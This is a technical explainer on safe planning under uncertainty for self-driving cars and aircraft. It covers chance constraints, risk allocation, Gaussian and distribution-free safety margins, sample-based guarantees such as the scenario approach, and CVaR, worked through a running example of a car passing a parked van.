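# Safe planning under uncertainty in autonomous driving and aviation: chance constraints, surrogate models and safety assurance

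## Failure probability limits and surrogate models: the basic ideas

Safe planning under uncertainty is the part of control engineering and artificial intelligence that deals with machines that must act on incomplete information. A self-driving car can only estimate its position, what the people around it will do, and how sharply it will slow on a wet road. *Planning under uncertainty in safety-critical systems* (Jamgochian, 2024) lists the usual sources of uncertainty: inexact sensing and actuation, imperfect information, unclear objectives and the unknown motives of others. Planning as if everything will go as expected ignores all of these.

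Engineers usually cannot eliminate the risk of failure. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) point out that a wider safety margin makes the path longer, and that a disturbance large enough to push the vehicle across the margin is nearly always still possible. Passengers therefore have to accept some risk, but they need a limit on it. A chance constraint sets this limit by requiring the probability of a stated failure to stay at or below a chosen number. Checking the constraint can take far more computation than a vehicle has time for, so engineers often use a surrogate model, which is a quick approximation of a calculation, simulator or system that is slow, expensive or unavailable.

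### A parked van and an approaching aircraft

A car is driving along a street where a parked van hides part of the pavement. A pedestrian may step out from behind the van, or nobody may be there. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the car's position and speed, whether there is a pedestrian, and, if so, the pedestrian's position and speed. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) models a scene of this kind with a variable that equals 1 if there is a pedestrian and 0 if there is not. The car can measure its own part of the state fairly well, but the pedestrian's part is hidden from it.

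So the car works with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, given what it has observed. Suppose it starts with a 5% probability that someone is behind the van. While the van blocks the whole hiding place, the camera image would look the same whether or not someone is there, so the probability should stay at 5%. Once the car has moved far enough forward to see half the places where a person could stand, it would miss a pedestrian only half the time. If the image still shows no one, the probability falls to (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95), or about 2.6%. A *policy* is a rule that maps a state or belief to an action. A crude example is "Slow to 12 mph whenever the probability of a hidden pedestrian exceeds 2%."

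Something close to this happened in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. According to the preliminary account in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone when a nine-year-old crossed between two vehicles in a stopped queue. The car struck her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that the company's model predicts a contact speed of about 14 mph for an attentive human driver. That comparison covers only what happened after she came into view. *ODI Resume* (2026), from the road safety regulator NHTSA, opens an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution"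 so close to a school at drop-off time, which is largely a question about the car's belief and policy before she came into view.

An aircraft's sensors can usually detect other aircraft, but they measure position and velocity imprecisely. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Once a second, it computes a probability distribution over the positions and velocities of the two aircraft (the belief) and uses it to look up the best advice in a large table (the policy). Pilots' responses are also uncertain. The older system, TCAS, used a deterministic model in which pilots respond as instructed. Over Überlingen in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb, but the pilot followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend and collided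 with another aircraft whose pilot was obeying TCAS.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, puts these pieces into one mathematical model of sequential choice with a hidden state. It contains the possible states s, actions a and observations o; a transition model T, which gives the probability of each next state; an observation model O, which gives the probability of each sensor reading; a reward R; and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how things got there. After an action and an observation, the old belief b becomes a new belief b′:

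b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) ∫ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ds

This is the van calculation in general form. The integral predicts where everything will be, and the factor in front reweights each possibility by how well it fits the sensor reading.

A *failure event* is the outcome to avoid, defined precisely enough that its occurrences can be counted. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) marks some combinations of state and action as failures, and a whole run fails if it ever enters one of them. In the paper's simplified aircraft model, the failure event is a near mid-air collision, defined as a vertical separation of 50 metres or less when the time to collision reaches zero. Driving has no equally clear-cut definition, and a failure probability means little until someone decides whether, for example, a touch at 3 mph counts.

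### Penalising failure or capping its probability

Suppose the car can pass the van at three speeds, with these invented figures:

| Speed | Time lost | Probability of hitting someone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0 seconds | 1 in 10,000 |
| 15 mph | 2 seconds | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 mph | 5 seconds | 1 in 1,000,000 |

One way to plan for safety is to maximise expected reward − λ × P(failure), where λ is the penalty for one failure. ACAS X takes this approach, with large penalties for near mid-air collisions and small ones for disturbing the pilots. Choosing λ is difficult. If the engineer sets the penalty for a collision equal to 10,000 seconds of delay, the car's best speed is 20 mph. At 100,000 seconds it is 15 mph, and at a million seconds it is 10 mph. None of these penalties is obviously right, and the engineer learns the failure probability each one produces only after computing the policy.

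The alternative is to name the probability directly:

**maximise expected reward subject to P(failure) ≤ Δ**

Here Δ is the *risk limit*, the largest failure probability that the chance constraint allows. For a POMDP with starting belief b₀, the reward term is the expected sum of γᵗR over time, and P(failure) is the probability that the run ever enters a failure state. With Δ set to 1 in 100,000, the car passes the van at 15 mph.

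So far, a penalty of 100,000 seconds and a limit of 1 in 100,000 give the same answer. Suppose rain then triples all three collision probabilities. The car with the penalty still drives at 15 mph, because its total there, including the expected penalty, is 5 seconds, against 5.3 at the next-best speed. It now runs three times the intended risk. The car with the limit slows to 10 mph. In this sense a penalty "cannot explicitly bound the probability of mission failure", as Tech Briefs wrote of planning work by Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

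The two formulations are still closely related. In the rain, any penalty above about 111,000 seconds would have slowed the car to 10 mph, and an algorithm can search for such a penalty so that an engineer doesn't have to guess it. Ono does roughly this, moving a conservative version of the constraint into the cost function and solving for its weight. Other planners only penalize exceeding the limit. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, a robot-planning paper from October 2026, uses a "soft chance constraint", a cost that stays near zero while the collision probability is below the threshold and grows steeply above it. A planner of this type can still exceed the limit if the reward for doing so is large enough.

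The idea of capping the probability of failure dates to Charnes and Cooper's work on industrial planning over time in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) describes a method that permits constraint violations "up to specified probability limits". Blackmore, Ono and Williams applied the idea to autonomous vehicles in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*. Their planner gives errors a probability distribution, whereas earlier planners assumed that errors stay inside a known set.

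The cap has several weaknesses. It doesn't reward being safer than the limit, so once the collision probability is below Δ, the car will not accept a delay of a tenth of a second to make a collision ten times less likely. It may also rule out every action, for example when a child is already in the road, whereas a penalty still ranks the bad options. The cap also ignores the severity of failures. If the failure event is "contact", then contact at 6 mph counts the same as contact at 14 mph. An old critique in operations research, *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared the approach with models that penalize the corrective action needed after a violation, and judged it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

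*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) identifies a subtler flaw in the formula. The expected reward averages over every run, including those that end in failure. A quadcopter that crashes early uses little battery, so a crash can score well, and a planner that is still below its risk limit may steer towards such failures. The paper proposes counting only the safe runs in the objective. Penalties are still not the better choice for a safety argument, which will eventually need the probability of failure. But a planner can satisfy P(failure) ≤ Δ and still drive badly.

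### What the limit covers

A plan can fail at many time steps, and there are often many obstacles it could hit. An *individual chance constraint* limits the probability of failure at a single time step or with a single obstacle. A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability of any failure across all time steps and obstacles. If a plan has 50 steps with a 1% limit on each, and failures at different steps are independent, the probability of at least one failure can reach 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. It can reach 50% if failures never coincide, and is at most 1% if they always coincide.

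Passengers care about the joint failure probability, since they want to arrive without any collision. Planners often split a joint limit into individual ones because these are easier to compute with. When errors follow a bell curve, each individual limit becomes a fixed margin. Miller and Wagner studied joint limits in 1965, in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, but "joint" doesn't always refer to the whole trip, so its meaning needs checking in each paper. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) sets a "joint" limit that covers all obstacles but applies to each time step separately. *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) also uses the word for several requirements at a single step.

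A risk limit needs a unit to be meaningful. Suppose the limit is one in a million. If it applies to each time step and there are ten steps a second, an hour of driving contains 36,000 steps and the failure probability for that hour could reach 3.6%. If it applies to each encounter and the car passes 40 parked vans an hour, the hourly probability is at most 0.004%, which is 900 times lower. At 20 mph the car passes two vans a mile, so the per-encounter limit is equivalent to a limit of two in a million per mile.

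When a vehicle replans, a joint limit on the failure probability of each plan does not limit the failure probability of the whole trip. For example, a car that plans four seconds ahead and replans ten times a second makes thousands of overlapping plans on one trip.

Aviation safety targets usually apply per flight hour, while a collision avoidance system handles one encounter at a time. Converting between the two requires knowing how often encounters happen. A failure probability of 1% per encounter equals one in a million per flight hour if encounters occur once every 10,000 flight hours, and one in 100,000 if they occur once every 1,000. The encounter rate depends on the airspace, so it can't be determined from the planner alone.

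### Surrogate models

Estimating small probabilities by simulation takes a lot of computation. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 occurs on average once in 100,000 simulated runs, and a planner would have to repeat those runs for every option it considers, several times a second.

*Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems* (Giacomini and Díez, 2026) describes a surrogate as a function S that approximates a quantity of interest x for given inputs μ, so that x(μ) ≈ S(μ). In the simplest case, the engineer runs the slow calculation at selected inputs, picks a type of function, such as a polynomial or a neural network, and fits it to the results by minimizing some measure of error. Each new answer then takes almost no computation. The approximation will be wrong somewhere, though, and a small average error gives little assurance of safety if the large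 errors occur in the few situations that lead to a crash.

How much a surrogate's error matters depends on where the surrogate is used. Inside the planner, it estimates quantities such as the failure probability of each option; ConstrainedZero trains a neural network to do this. If the estimate is too low, the planner can choose an action that exceeds the failure probability limit even though the estimate is within it.

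A surrogate can also replace another function on board. For example, a small neural network can replace the ACAS X table, which takes up about 300 MB. The pilot then hears the network's advice, so wherever the network's output differs from the table, the pilot gets advice that the original optimisation did not produce.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a surrogate to the results of computationally intensive simulations to predict where a finished system will fail and how often. A surrogate used in testing doesn't control the vehicle, so an error in it makes the safety estimate wrong but doesn't change the vehicle's behaviour.

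### Failure probability and confidence level

Suppose a team runs 3,000 independent simulations of the car passing the van, drawn from the conditions the team cares about, and sees no collision. The failure probability could still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, the team would see no collisions in 3,000 simulations about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and less often if the probability were higher. The team can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 0.1%.

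The 0.1% is a bound on how often the car hits someone, and the 95% is the *confidence level*, which is how often the statistical procedure gives a valid bound. A total of about 4,600 clean runs would raise the confidence to 99% for the same bound, without making the car any safer. With the original 3,000 runs, the team could claim 99% confidence only for a weaker bound of about 0.15%.

Papers on chance constraints often use "confidence" to mean one minus the risk limit. *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026), on spacecraft, describes a risk bound of 0.001 as "99.9% confidence". *U-OBCA* (2026), on vehicles avoiding obstacles, calls 1 − α the "confidence level", where α is the upper limit on collision probability. Neither figure measures how much data supports the probability model.

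## Converting a probability limit into safety margins

A planner can find the shortest path that keeps a set distance from a van much more easily than the shortest path with at most a 1% chance of touching it. *Constraint tightening* converts the probability limit into a distance by adding a margin to an ordinary constraint on the planned position. The margin is wide enough that the real position satisfies the original constraint with the required probability.

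In the earlier example of the car passing a parked van, the car's real sideways position differs from the planned one by a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 m. If the error follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and the probability of contact at any one moment must not exceed 1%, the plan must leave at least 0.70 m between the car and the van.

### From a probability to a distance

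Let x be the car's position, with mean μ (the planned position) and covariance Σ, a matrix that holds the size of the error in each direction and how the errors vary together. The side of the van is a flat surface. The car is clear of it when a·x ≤ b, where a is a vector of length one pointing at the surface and b is the surface's position in that direction. The chance constraint is P(a·x ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε, and four steps turn it into a margin:

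1. The quantity a·x is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is also Gaussian, with mean a·μ and variance aᵀΣa.
2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standard Gaussian variable, so P(a·x ≤ b) = Φ((b − a·μ) / √(aᵀΣa)). Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z.
3. This probability is at least 1 − ε exactly when (b − a·μ) / √(aᵀΣa) is at least z, where z is the number for which Φ(z) = 1 − ε.
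4. Rearranging gives **a·μ + z√(aᵀΣa) ≤ b**.

The last line no longer contains the random position, so the planner only has to choose the planned position μ. For a Gaussian error, this line holds exactly when the chance constraint does. With ε = 0.01, z is 2.326 and the margin is 2.326 × 0.3 = 0.70 m.

The vector a matters when the surface isn't parallel to the road. Suppose the error along the road has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, independent of the sideways error, and a wall stands at 30 degrees to the road. The standard deviation towards the wall is then √(0.75 × 0.3² + 0.25 × 0.5²) = 0.36 m, and the margin is 0.84 m.

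An obstacle's position can be uncertain too. *A Real-Time Approach for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Dynamic Obstacles* (Castillo-Lopez, Ludivig and colleagues, 2020) adds the obstacle's variance to the vehicle's. For a pedestrian whose position has a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 m, and the margin rises to 1.16 m.

The covariance comes from a model of the vehicle's motion. *Mean and Covariance Based Control and Safety Verification of Probabilistic Dynamical Systems* (Jasour, 2019) covers the linear case, in which the next state is Ax + Bu + w for a control input u and a random disturbance w. The mean μ becomes Aμ + Bu, and the covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ plus the covariance of w. Since u doesn't affect the covariance, a program can compute every margin before searching for a path. It then enlarges each obstacle by its margin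 and plans as if there were no uncertainty. A program that uses covariance steering can't compute the margins in advance, because it also designs the feedback that shrinks the error.

### Sharing one limit among many steps

The 0.70-metre margin covers a single moment. Suppose the plan has 20 time steps and the 1% limit is joint, covering all of them. The exact probability of contact is an integral over all 20 positions at once, which is slow to compute. *Boole's inequality* avoids the integral:

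P(failure at any step) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + P(failure at step 2) + … + P(failure at step 20)

This is true whether or not the failures are independent. If each of the 20 steps meets its own limit and those limits add up to no more than 1%, the joint limit holds. Splitting the 1% equally gives each step 0.05%, which raises z to 3.29 and the margin to 0.99 m. The 1% must also be split among obstacles. With three vans, there are 60 combinations of step and van, and the margin rises to 1.08 m.

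Some planners divide the probability limit into more shares than they need. The car hits the van only if it is on the inner side of all four of the van's faces at once, so it is enough to be clear of one face with the required probability. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Using Uncertainty Data in Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning*, nevertheless give every face a share. For one van and 20 steps, this makes 80 shares and a margin of 1.10 m. Castillo-Lopez and colleagues use a bound that doesn't split the limit over faces, which brings the margin back to 0.99 m with the same guarantee.

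The planner still has to choose which face to stay clear of at each step, which amounts to deciding whether to go left or right. Blackmore and colleagues search these choices by branch and bound, which discards groups of options once it can show that none of them beats the best plan so far. This finds the best solution to the tightened problem, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of obstacles. Castillo-Lopez and colleagues replace each enlarged box with a smooth ellipsoid around it, so the planner no longer has to choose a face. In a test with one obstacle, 40 steps and a 1% limit, their method was 142 times faster than the earlier one, and its path scored 4% worse on the planner's objective. They also used it to fly a quadcopter near two walking people.

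### Spending the limit where it helps

Dividing the 1% equally among the steps is rarely the best choice. Suppose the car is beside the van for only four of the 20 steps and has plenty of room during the other 16. The planner could allow a 0.24% risk at each of the four steps and 0.0025% at each of the others, which still adds up to 1%. The margin beside the van then falls from 0.99 m to 0.85 m. At the other steps it grows to 1.22 m, which the car has room for.

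Choosing each step's share of the allowed risk is called *risk allocation*. The algorithm in *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) starts with equal shares and computes the best path. At some steps the path runs along the edge of the margin, and at others it has room to spare. The algorithm takes part of the unused share from the steps with room, divides it equally among the steps without, and computes the path again. The new path can't be worse than the old one, because the old path still satisfies all the new margins. An MIT teaching note with the same title (Ayton and Levine, 2016) compares the result to a racing driver who takes most of the race's risk at the one corner where cutting close saves the most time.

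Ono and Williams tested iterative risk allocation on 237 random problems, each with 20 constraints and a joint limit of 5%. An older method that draws an ellipsoid around the likely errors needed almost four times as much control effort on average, and its failure probability was below 0.001%, far under the 5% limit. A sampling method called Particle Control produced plans almost as good as those from risk allocation, but took 212 seconds compared with 0.33 seconds. Iterative risk allocation is not guaranteed to find the best way to divide the risk among the constraints, but in these tests it came very close to the best result of slower algorithms.

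The gain from using unequal shares depends on how much the situation varies along the path. A car driving beside a continuous wall would need about the same margin at every step, so equal shares would be nearly optimal. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) applies unequal shares to plans that control the size of the error as well as the path. Earlier work on such plans had used constant shares.

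### What the Gaussian assumption buys and hides

All of these margins assume that the error follows a bell curve. If the engineer knows only the mean and the variance, *Cantelli's inequality* still gives a margin. For an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the probability of an error of at least t in one direction is at most σ² / (σ² + t²), whatever the distribution. Setting this bound equal to ε gives the margin t = σ√((1 − ε) / ε).

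| Limit on contact at one step | Gaussian margin | Cantelli margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 m | 3.0 m |
| 0.05% (1% shared equally by 20 steps) | 0.99 m | 13.4 m |
| 1 in a million | 1.43 m | 300 m |

No street has room for a 13.4 m margin, so the plan is possible only under the Gaussian assumption. The assumption reduces the margin by more as the probability limit gets stricter.

Cantelli's margin is so wide because it has to cover some very odd error distributions. The worst case for the 1% limit is a car that is 3 cm too far from the van 99% of the time and 3 m too close the other 1%. Its mean error is zero and its standard deviation is 0.3 m, just as in the Gaussian case. Real position errors don't follow this distribution, but they can also be small most of the time and occasionally much larger. For example, a localisation system's error may have a standard deviation of 0.22 m 99%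 of the time and 2 m the other 1%, when the system matches the wrong landmark. The overall standard deviation is again about 0.3 m.

For this system, the 0.70-metre margin is more than adequate, because the car would touch the van 0.46% of the time, against a limit of 1%. The 0.99-metre margin fails 0.31% of the time, about six times its limit of 0.05%. The 1.43-metre margin fails 0.24% of the time, about 2,400 times its limit of one in a million. Wrongly assuming a bell curve therefore does no harm at a 1% limit, but it makes the margins unsafe at the stricter limits that matter for public safety. A small test can easily miss the problem. Fifty independent measurements have about a 60% chance of containing no wrong match, and the errors would then fit a bell curve well.

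*Stochastic model predictive control with joint chance constraints* combines Cantelli's inequality with risk allocation for systems whose disturbances have a known mean and variance but an unknown distribution shape. This approach may suit a process with room for wide margins. Methods that work directly from samples, or that protect against every distribution close to the observed data, are designed to give narrower margins without assuming a particular shape.

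Even if the error is Gaussian, someone has to estimate its standard deviation. If the estimate is 0.3 m but the true value is 0.4 m, the 0.99-metre margin fails 0.68% of the time, about 14 times its limit. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour widen the margin to allow for errors in the estimated mean and covariance. In a one-dimensional version of their formula, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.3 m, the 1% margin rises from 0.70 m to 0.87 m if the estimate comes from 100 measurements, and to 1.49 m if it comes from ten. Both wider margins hold with at least 90% confidence. The calculation still assumes Gaussian error, so it wouldn't protect the car from an error caused by using the wrong landmark.

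Predicting how the error changes as the vehicle moves requires a further approximation. A Gaussian error stays Gaussian only while the equations of motion are linear, and steering makes them nonlinear. Like many planners, the one by Castillo-Lopez and colleagues updates the covariance using a linear approximation to the motion at each step, so its guarantee depends on the error being small enough for that approximation to hold.

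### Testing the branches of a tree

The margins used so far in an optimisation problem also work in planners that search by trial and error. A *rapidly exploring random tree*, or RRT, starts from the vehicle's position. The planner repeatedly picks a random point, finds the closest position already in the tree, and simulates a short movement from there towards the point. If the movement hits nothing, it becomes a new branch. The search ends when a branch reaches the goal.

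In the chance-constrained version, which Luders, Kothari and How published in 2010, each node of the tree also has a covariance. As Jasour describes it, the planner approximates the motion with a linear model near each new branch, updates the mean and covariance, and keeps the branch only if the mean is outside every enlarged obstacle. *Probabilistically Safe Avoidance of Dynamic Obstacles with Uncertain Motion Patterns* (2011) adds predictions of where moving obstacles will go and demonstrates real-time planning in simulation. The theoretical guarantees cover linear systems with Gaussian uncertainty.

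*Gaussian belief trees*, a 2022 method by Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, also account for the measurements that the vehicle will make as it drives. The planner can't predict those measurements, but it can calculate how accurate they will make the position estimate. The car's true position will differ from the estimate, and the estimate will vary around the planned path as the car corrects its course. The variances of these two errors add. If the first has a standard deviation of 0.24 m and the second 0.18 m, the total standard deviation is 0.3 m, as in the example, and the margin for a 1% limit is again 0.70 m. A planner that counted only the first error would use a margin of 0.56 m.

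### Collisions between time steps

A plan that is safe at every time step can still be unsafe between steps. At 20 mph, a car moves 4.5 m in a half-second step, which is enough to pass a bollard between two checks. Uncertainty also grows until the next measurement reduces it, so a check made just after each measurement uses the smallest uncertainty.

Mazouz, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning*, extend the test to the time in between. They calculate how the mean and covariance change continuously and track h, the distance by which the planned position clears the tightened constraint. The plan passes while h is at least zero. They prove that if h starts at or above zero and its rate of change is never below −h, then h can't become negative. This condition allows h to shrink, but the maximum rate at which it can do so decreases as h approaches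 zero.

They compared this continuous-time planner with one that checks for collisions only at measurement times, using a probability limit of 10%, four environments and 5,000 simulated runs. In the easiest environment, the continuous-time planner reached the goal without a collision in every run, and the other planner did so in about 65%. In the hardest, which has a narrow passage, the rates were about 95% and 6%. The continuous-time planner was usually slightly slower, but in the hardest environment, with the simpler of two vehicle models, it took 8.3 seconds to plan and the other took 9.0.

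The program checks the condition on a fine grid of times, so the check is exact at those times and approximate between them. Mazouz and colleagues bound the error and note that an exact certificate would need more information about how fast h can change. More importantly, the 10% limit applies at each instant, not to the run as a whole. The simulated plans failed less than 10% of the time over whole runs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

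Using finer steps doesn't solve the problem, because Boole's inequality then requires a wider margin for the same motion. The margin beside the van would grow from 0.99 m with 20 steps to 1.17 m with 200 and 1.33 m with 2,000. *Chance-Constrained Path Planning with Continuous Time Safety Guarantees* (Ariu, Fang and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the reflection principle, a theorem about random motion. If an error wanders with no tendency to go either way, the probability that it crosses a fixed line at some time during an interval is twice the probability that it is beyond the line at the end. Halving the 0.05% share of each of the 20 steps therefore covers the whole interval, and the margin becomes 1.04 m. The method assumes this kind of motion, but a car that steers back towards its path can cross the line and return before the interval ends, so its probability of crossing may be more than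 twice its probability of being beyond the line at the end.

### When failures come together

Boole's inequality bounds the probability of any failure by adding up the probabilities at each step, so a run that fails at two steps is counted twice. If failures at different steps are independent, the bound is almost exact. With a 0.05% chance of failure at each of 20 steps, the sum is 1% and the true probability of at least one failure is 0.995%. Allowing for the difference would narrow the safety margin by less than a millimetre.

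But a car's position errors are not independent. If it is half a metre too close to the van now, it will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later. In the extreme case, a misaligned map shifts the car by the same amount at all 20 steps, so it either touches the van at every step or never does. The 0.99 m margin then gives a joint failure probability of 0.05%, although 0.70 m would have met the 1% limit. The extra 29 cm makes the plan 20 times safer than required. Ono and Williams measured less excess caution in their plans, which had a limit of 5% and an average failure probability of 3.78%, so about a quarter of the allowed risk went unused.

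Recovering the loss requires calculating the probability of failure over the whole run. Schmid and colleagues use *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the last step and computes the best action in every state. A run that fails enters a state it can never leave, so it counts as one failure however long it would have spent inside the obstacle. The method doesn't need shares or Boole's inequality. It also produces a policy rather than a fixed path, so the vehicle can respond to what has happened so far.

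The difficulty is the amount of computation. The test vehicle has only two position coordinates, but tracking the cost as well gives a grid of 50 × 50 × 225 states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. One pass through the grid took 80 to 110 seconds, and finding the right balance between cost and safety takes several passes. The grid also introduces an error, for which the paper derives a bound, and the planner has to raise its target safety level by that amount. A version using reinforcement learning avoided the grid but took 91 to 132 minutes to train, and its successful runs had higher costs than those from dynamic programming in three of the four environments.

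Schmid and colleagues compare two joint formulations with each other, so their results don't show how much a planner would gain by giving up Boole's inequality. In the van example, giving it up would shrink the margin by at most 29 cm if the margin is the same at every step, because even a single step needs 0.70 m. Replacing the Gaussian assumption with Cantelli's inequality adds more than 12 m to the same margin.

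## Guarantees built from samples and past data

In the van example, a 1% joint limit requires a margin of 0.99 m if the position error follows a bell curve, and 13.4 m if the planner knows only the error's mean and variance. Engineers usually know more, because they have a log of past errors or a simulator that generates new ones. Several methods use such samples directly, without a formula for the distribution. Their guarantees depend on having enough samples, drawn from the conditions the vehicle will meet.

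### Counting failures in sampled runs

The most direct method is *Monte Carlo approximation*. The planner draws N possible runs, each with an error for each of the 20 time steps, and counts the runs in which its plan touches the van. The fraction that fail estimates the joint failure probability. A run that touches the van at several steps counts only once, so correlated errors don't make the planner too cautious, as they do with Boole's inequality.

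With few samples, this estimate is unreliable. Suppose the limit is 5% and the planner accepts any plan that fails in at most five of 100 samples. A plan whose true failure probability is just over 5% will pass about 62% of the time. *CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a planner for robot arms, therefore lowers the number of failures allowed until a plan that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. This allows at most one failure in 100 samples, or 38 in 1,000.

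That calculation is correct for a plan chosen before the samples were drawn. But an optimiser compares many plans on the same samples and, among those that pass, keeps the one with the best objective value, so it tends to pick plans that passed by luck. A plan with a 6% failure probability has only a 1.5% chance of passing the one-failure test. If an optimiser tries 100 such plans and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 78%. Real candidate plans resemble each other, so the effect is smaller but hard to calculate.

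Testing the finished plan on fresh samples restores the guarantee. If the plan fails and the planner tries another, the test has to become stricter, because each retry is another chance for an unsafe plan to pass by luck.

The simplest fresh test allows no failures. If n independent trials all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, which is how 3,000 failure-free simulations gave a bound of 0.1%. A bound of 1% takes about 300 failure-free trials, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million. The same rule determines how many failure-free miles of driving a safety claim needs. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

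Brudermüller and colleagues also tested their planner without a fresh check of each plan. The planner used 200 samples of the obstacle's position, drawn from a distribution with three clusters. No more than 5% of its plans were supposed to exceed the limit, but the share that did was 2.6% with a limit of 5% and 6.9% with a limit of 20%, so skipping the check works approximately but not reliably. On a real robot arm crossing a conveyor belt, the planner used 100 samples and replanned three times a second. The method is for tasks in which a collision is undesirable but not catastrophic. With a limit of one in a million, 100 samples would almost never contain a failure, whether or not the plan met the limit.

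### The scenario approach

The *scenario approach* replaces the chance constraint with one ordinary constraint per sample, so the plan must be safe in all N sampled scenarios. Its main advantage is a theorem that holds even though the optimiser chose the plan using those same samples.

The theorem applies to convex problems, in which any point on a straight line between two acceptable plans is also acceptable. If a convex problem has d variables, at most d of the scenarios determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. The others therefore work much like a fresh test. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, give the resulting bound. If V is the true failure probability of the chosen plan and ε is the limit, then

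P(V > ε) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

The probability on the left is over the draw of the scenarios. To keep it below a chosen β, and so have confidence 1 − β, it is enough to take

**N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)**

Suppose the plan consists of 20 sideways positions, one for each time step, so d = 20. With ε = 1% and β = one in a million, the formula gives about 6,800 scenarios, and solving the longer expression directly gives about 4,900. Reducing β to one in a billion adds only about 1,400 scenarios to the 6,800. Reducing ε to one in a million instead would raise the 6,800 to 68 million.

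A joint limit needs no special treatment because, as *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) points out, several convex constraints that must hold together are still convex. Large numbers of variables are more of a problem. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) derives a sample count that grows with 1/ε² but doesn't depend directly on the number of variables, d. In its example with a 3% limit, this count is the smaller one when there are at least 573 variables.

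Driving past a van is a nonconvex problem, because a path halfway between passing on the left and passing on the right goes through the van. The theorem applies once the planner has fixed which face of the van to stay clear of at each step. With four faces and 20 steps there are about a trillion combinations, and if the planner uses the samples to choose among them, the bound has to hold for all of them. This can be done by dividing β by a trillion, which raises the number of samples, N, from 6,800 to only about 12,300, because N depends on the logarithm of β. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because every candidate plan has to satisfy thousands of constraints.

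Requiring safety in every scenario can also make the plan very cautious. Suppose the only variable is the car's distance from the van at one moment. The longer expression then gives 1,375 scenarios for a 1% limit and β of one in a million. If the error follows a bell curve, the largest of 1,375 errors is typically about 1 m, although a margin of 0.70 m would meet the limit. For the localisation system that matches the wrong landmark 1% of the time, about 14 of the scenarios contain a wrong match. The largest error is then typically about 3.3 m, although a margin of 0.55 m would meet the limit. Some versions of the method discard the worst scenarios and use a larger sample to compensate.

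The most important assumption is that the scenarios are independent draws from the distribution the vehicle will face. Zieglmeier and colleagues apply the approach to a linear model of a Boeing 747, where it violates far fewer constraints than the same controller without scenarios. They build each scenario by randomly drawing one of the controller's past one-step prediction errors for each future step. Thousands of scenarios drawn from a few hundred stored errors contain no more information than the errors themselves. Drawing separately for each step also removes any tendency for an error to persist from one step to the next, as it would with a misaligned map.

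### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint is hard to optimise partly because each sample either fails or doesn't, so a small change to the plan often makes no difference to the count. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, replaces the count with an average. Let g be how far the car overlaps the van in a given run, with negative values when it is clear. The CVaR of g at level ε is the mean of g over the worst ε share of runs. From N samples, the planner can compute it as

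CVaR = minₜ [ t + (1 / εN) Σᵢ max(gᵢ − t, 0) ]

If g is convex in the plan's variables, so is this expression, and standard software can handle it. Requiring CVaR ≤ 0 also guarantees that the chance constraint holds, because if the worst 1% of runs are clear of the van on average, no more than 1% of runs can overlap it.

The converse doesn't hold, so CVaR is stricter. For the bell-curve error and a 1% limit at one moment, the margin is 0.80 m instead of 0.70 m. For the localisation system with occasional wrong matches, it is 1.15 m instead of 0.55 m, because CVaR depends on both how often the rare errors occur and how large they are. This partly answers the objection that a cap on probability ignores severity, although metres of overlap are only a rough measure of harm.

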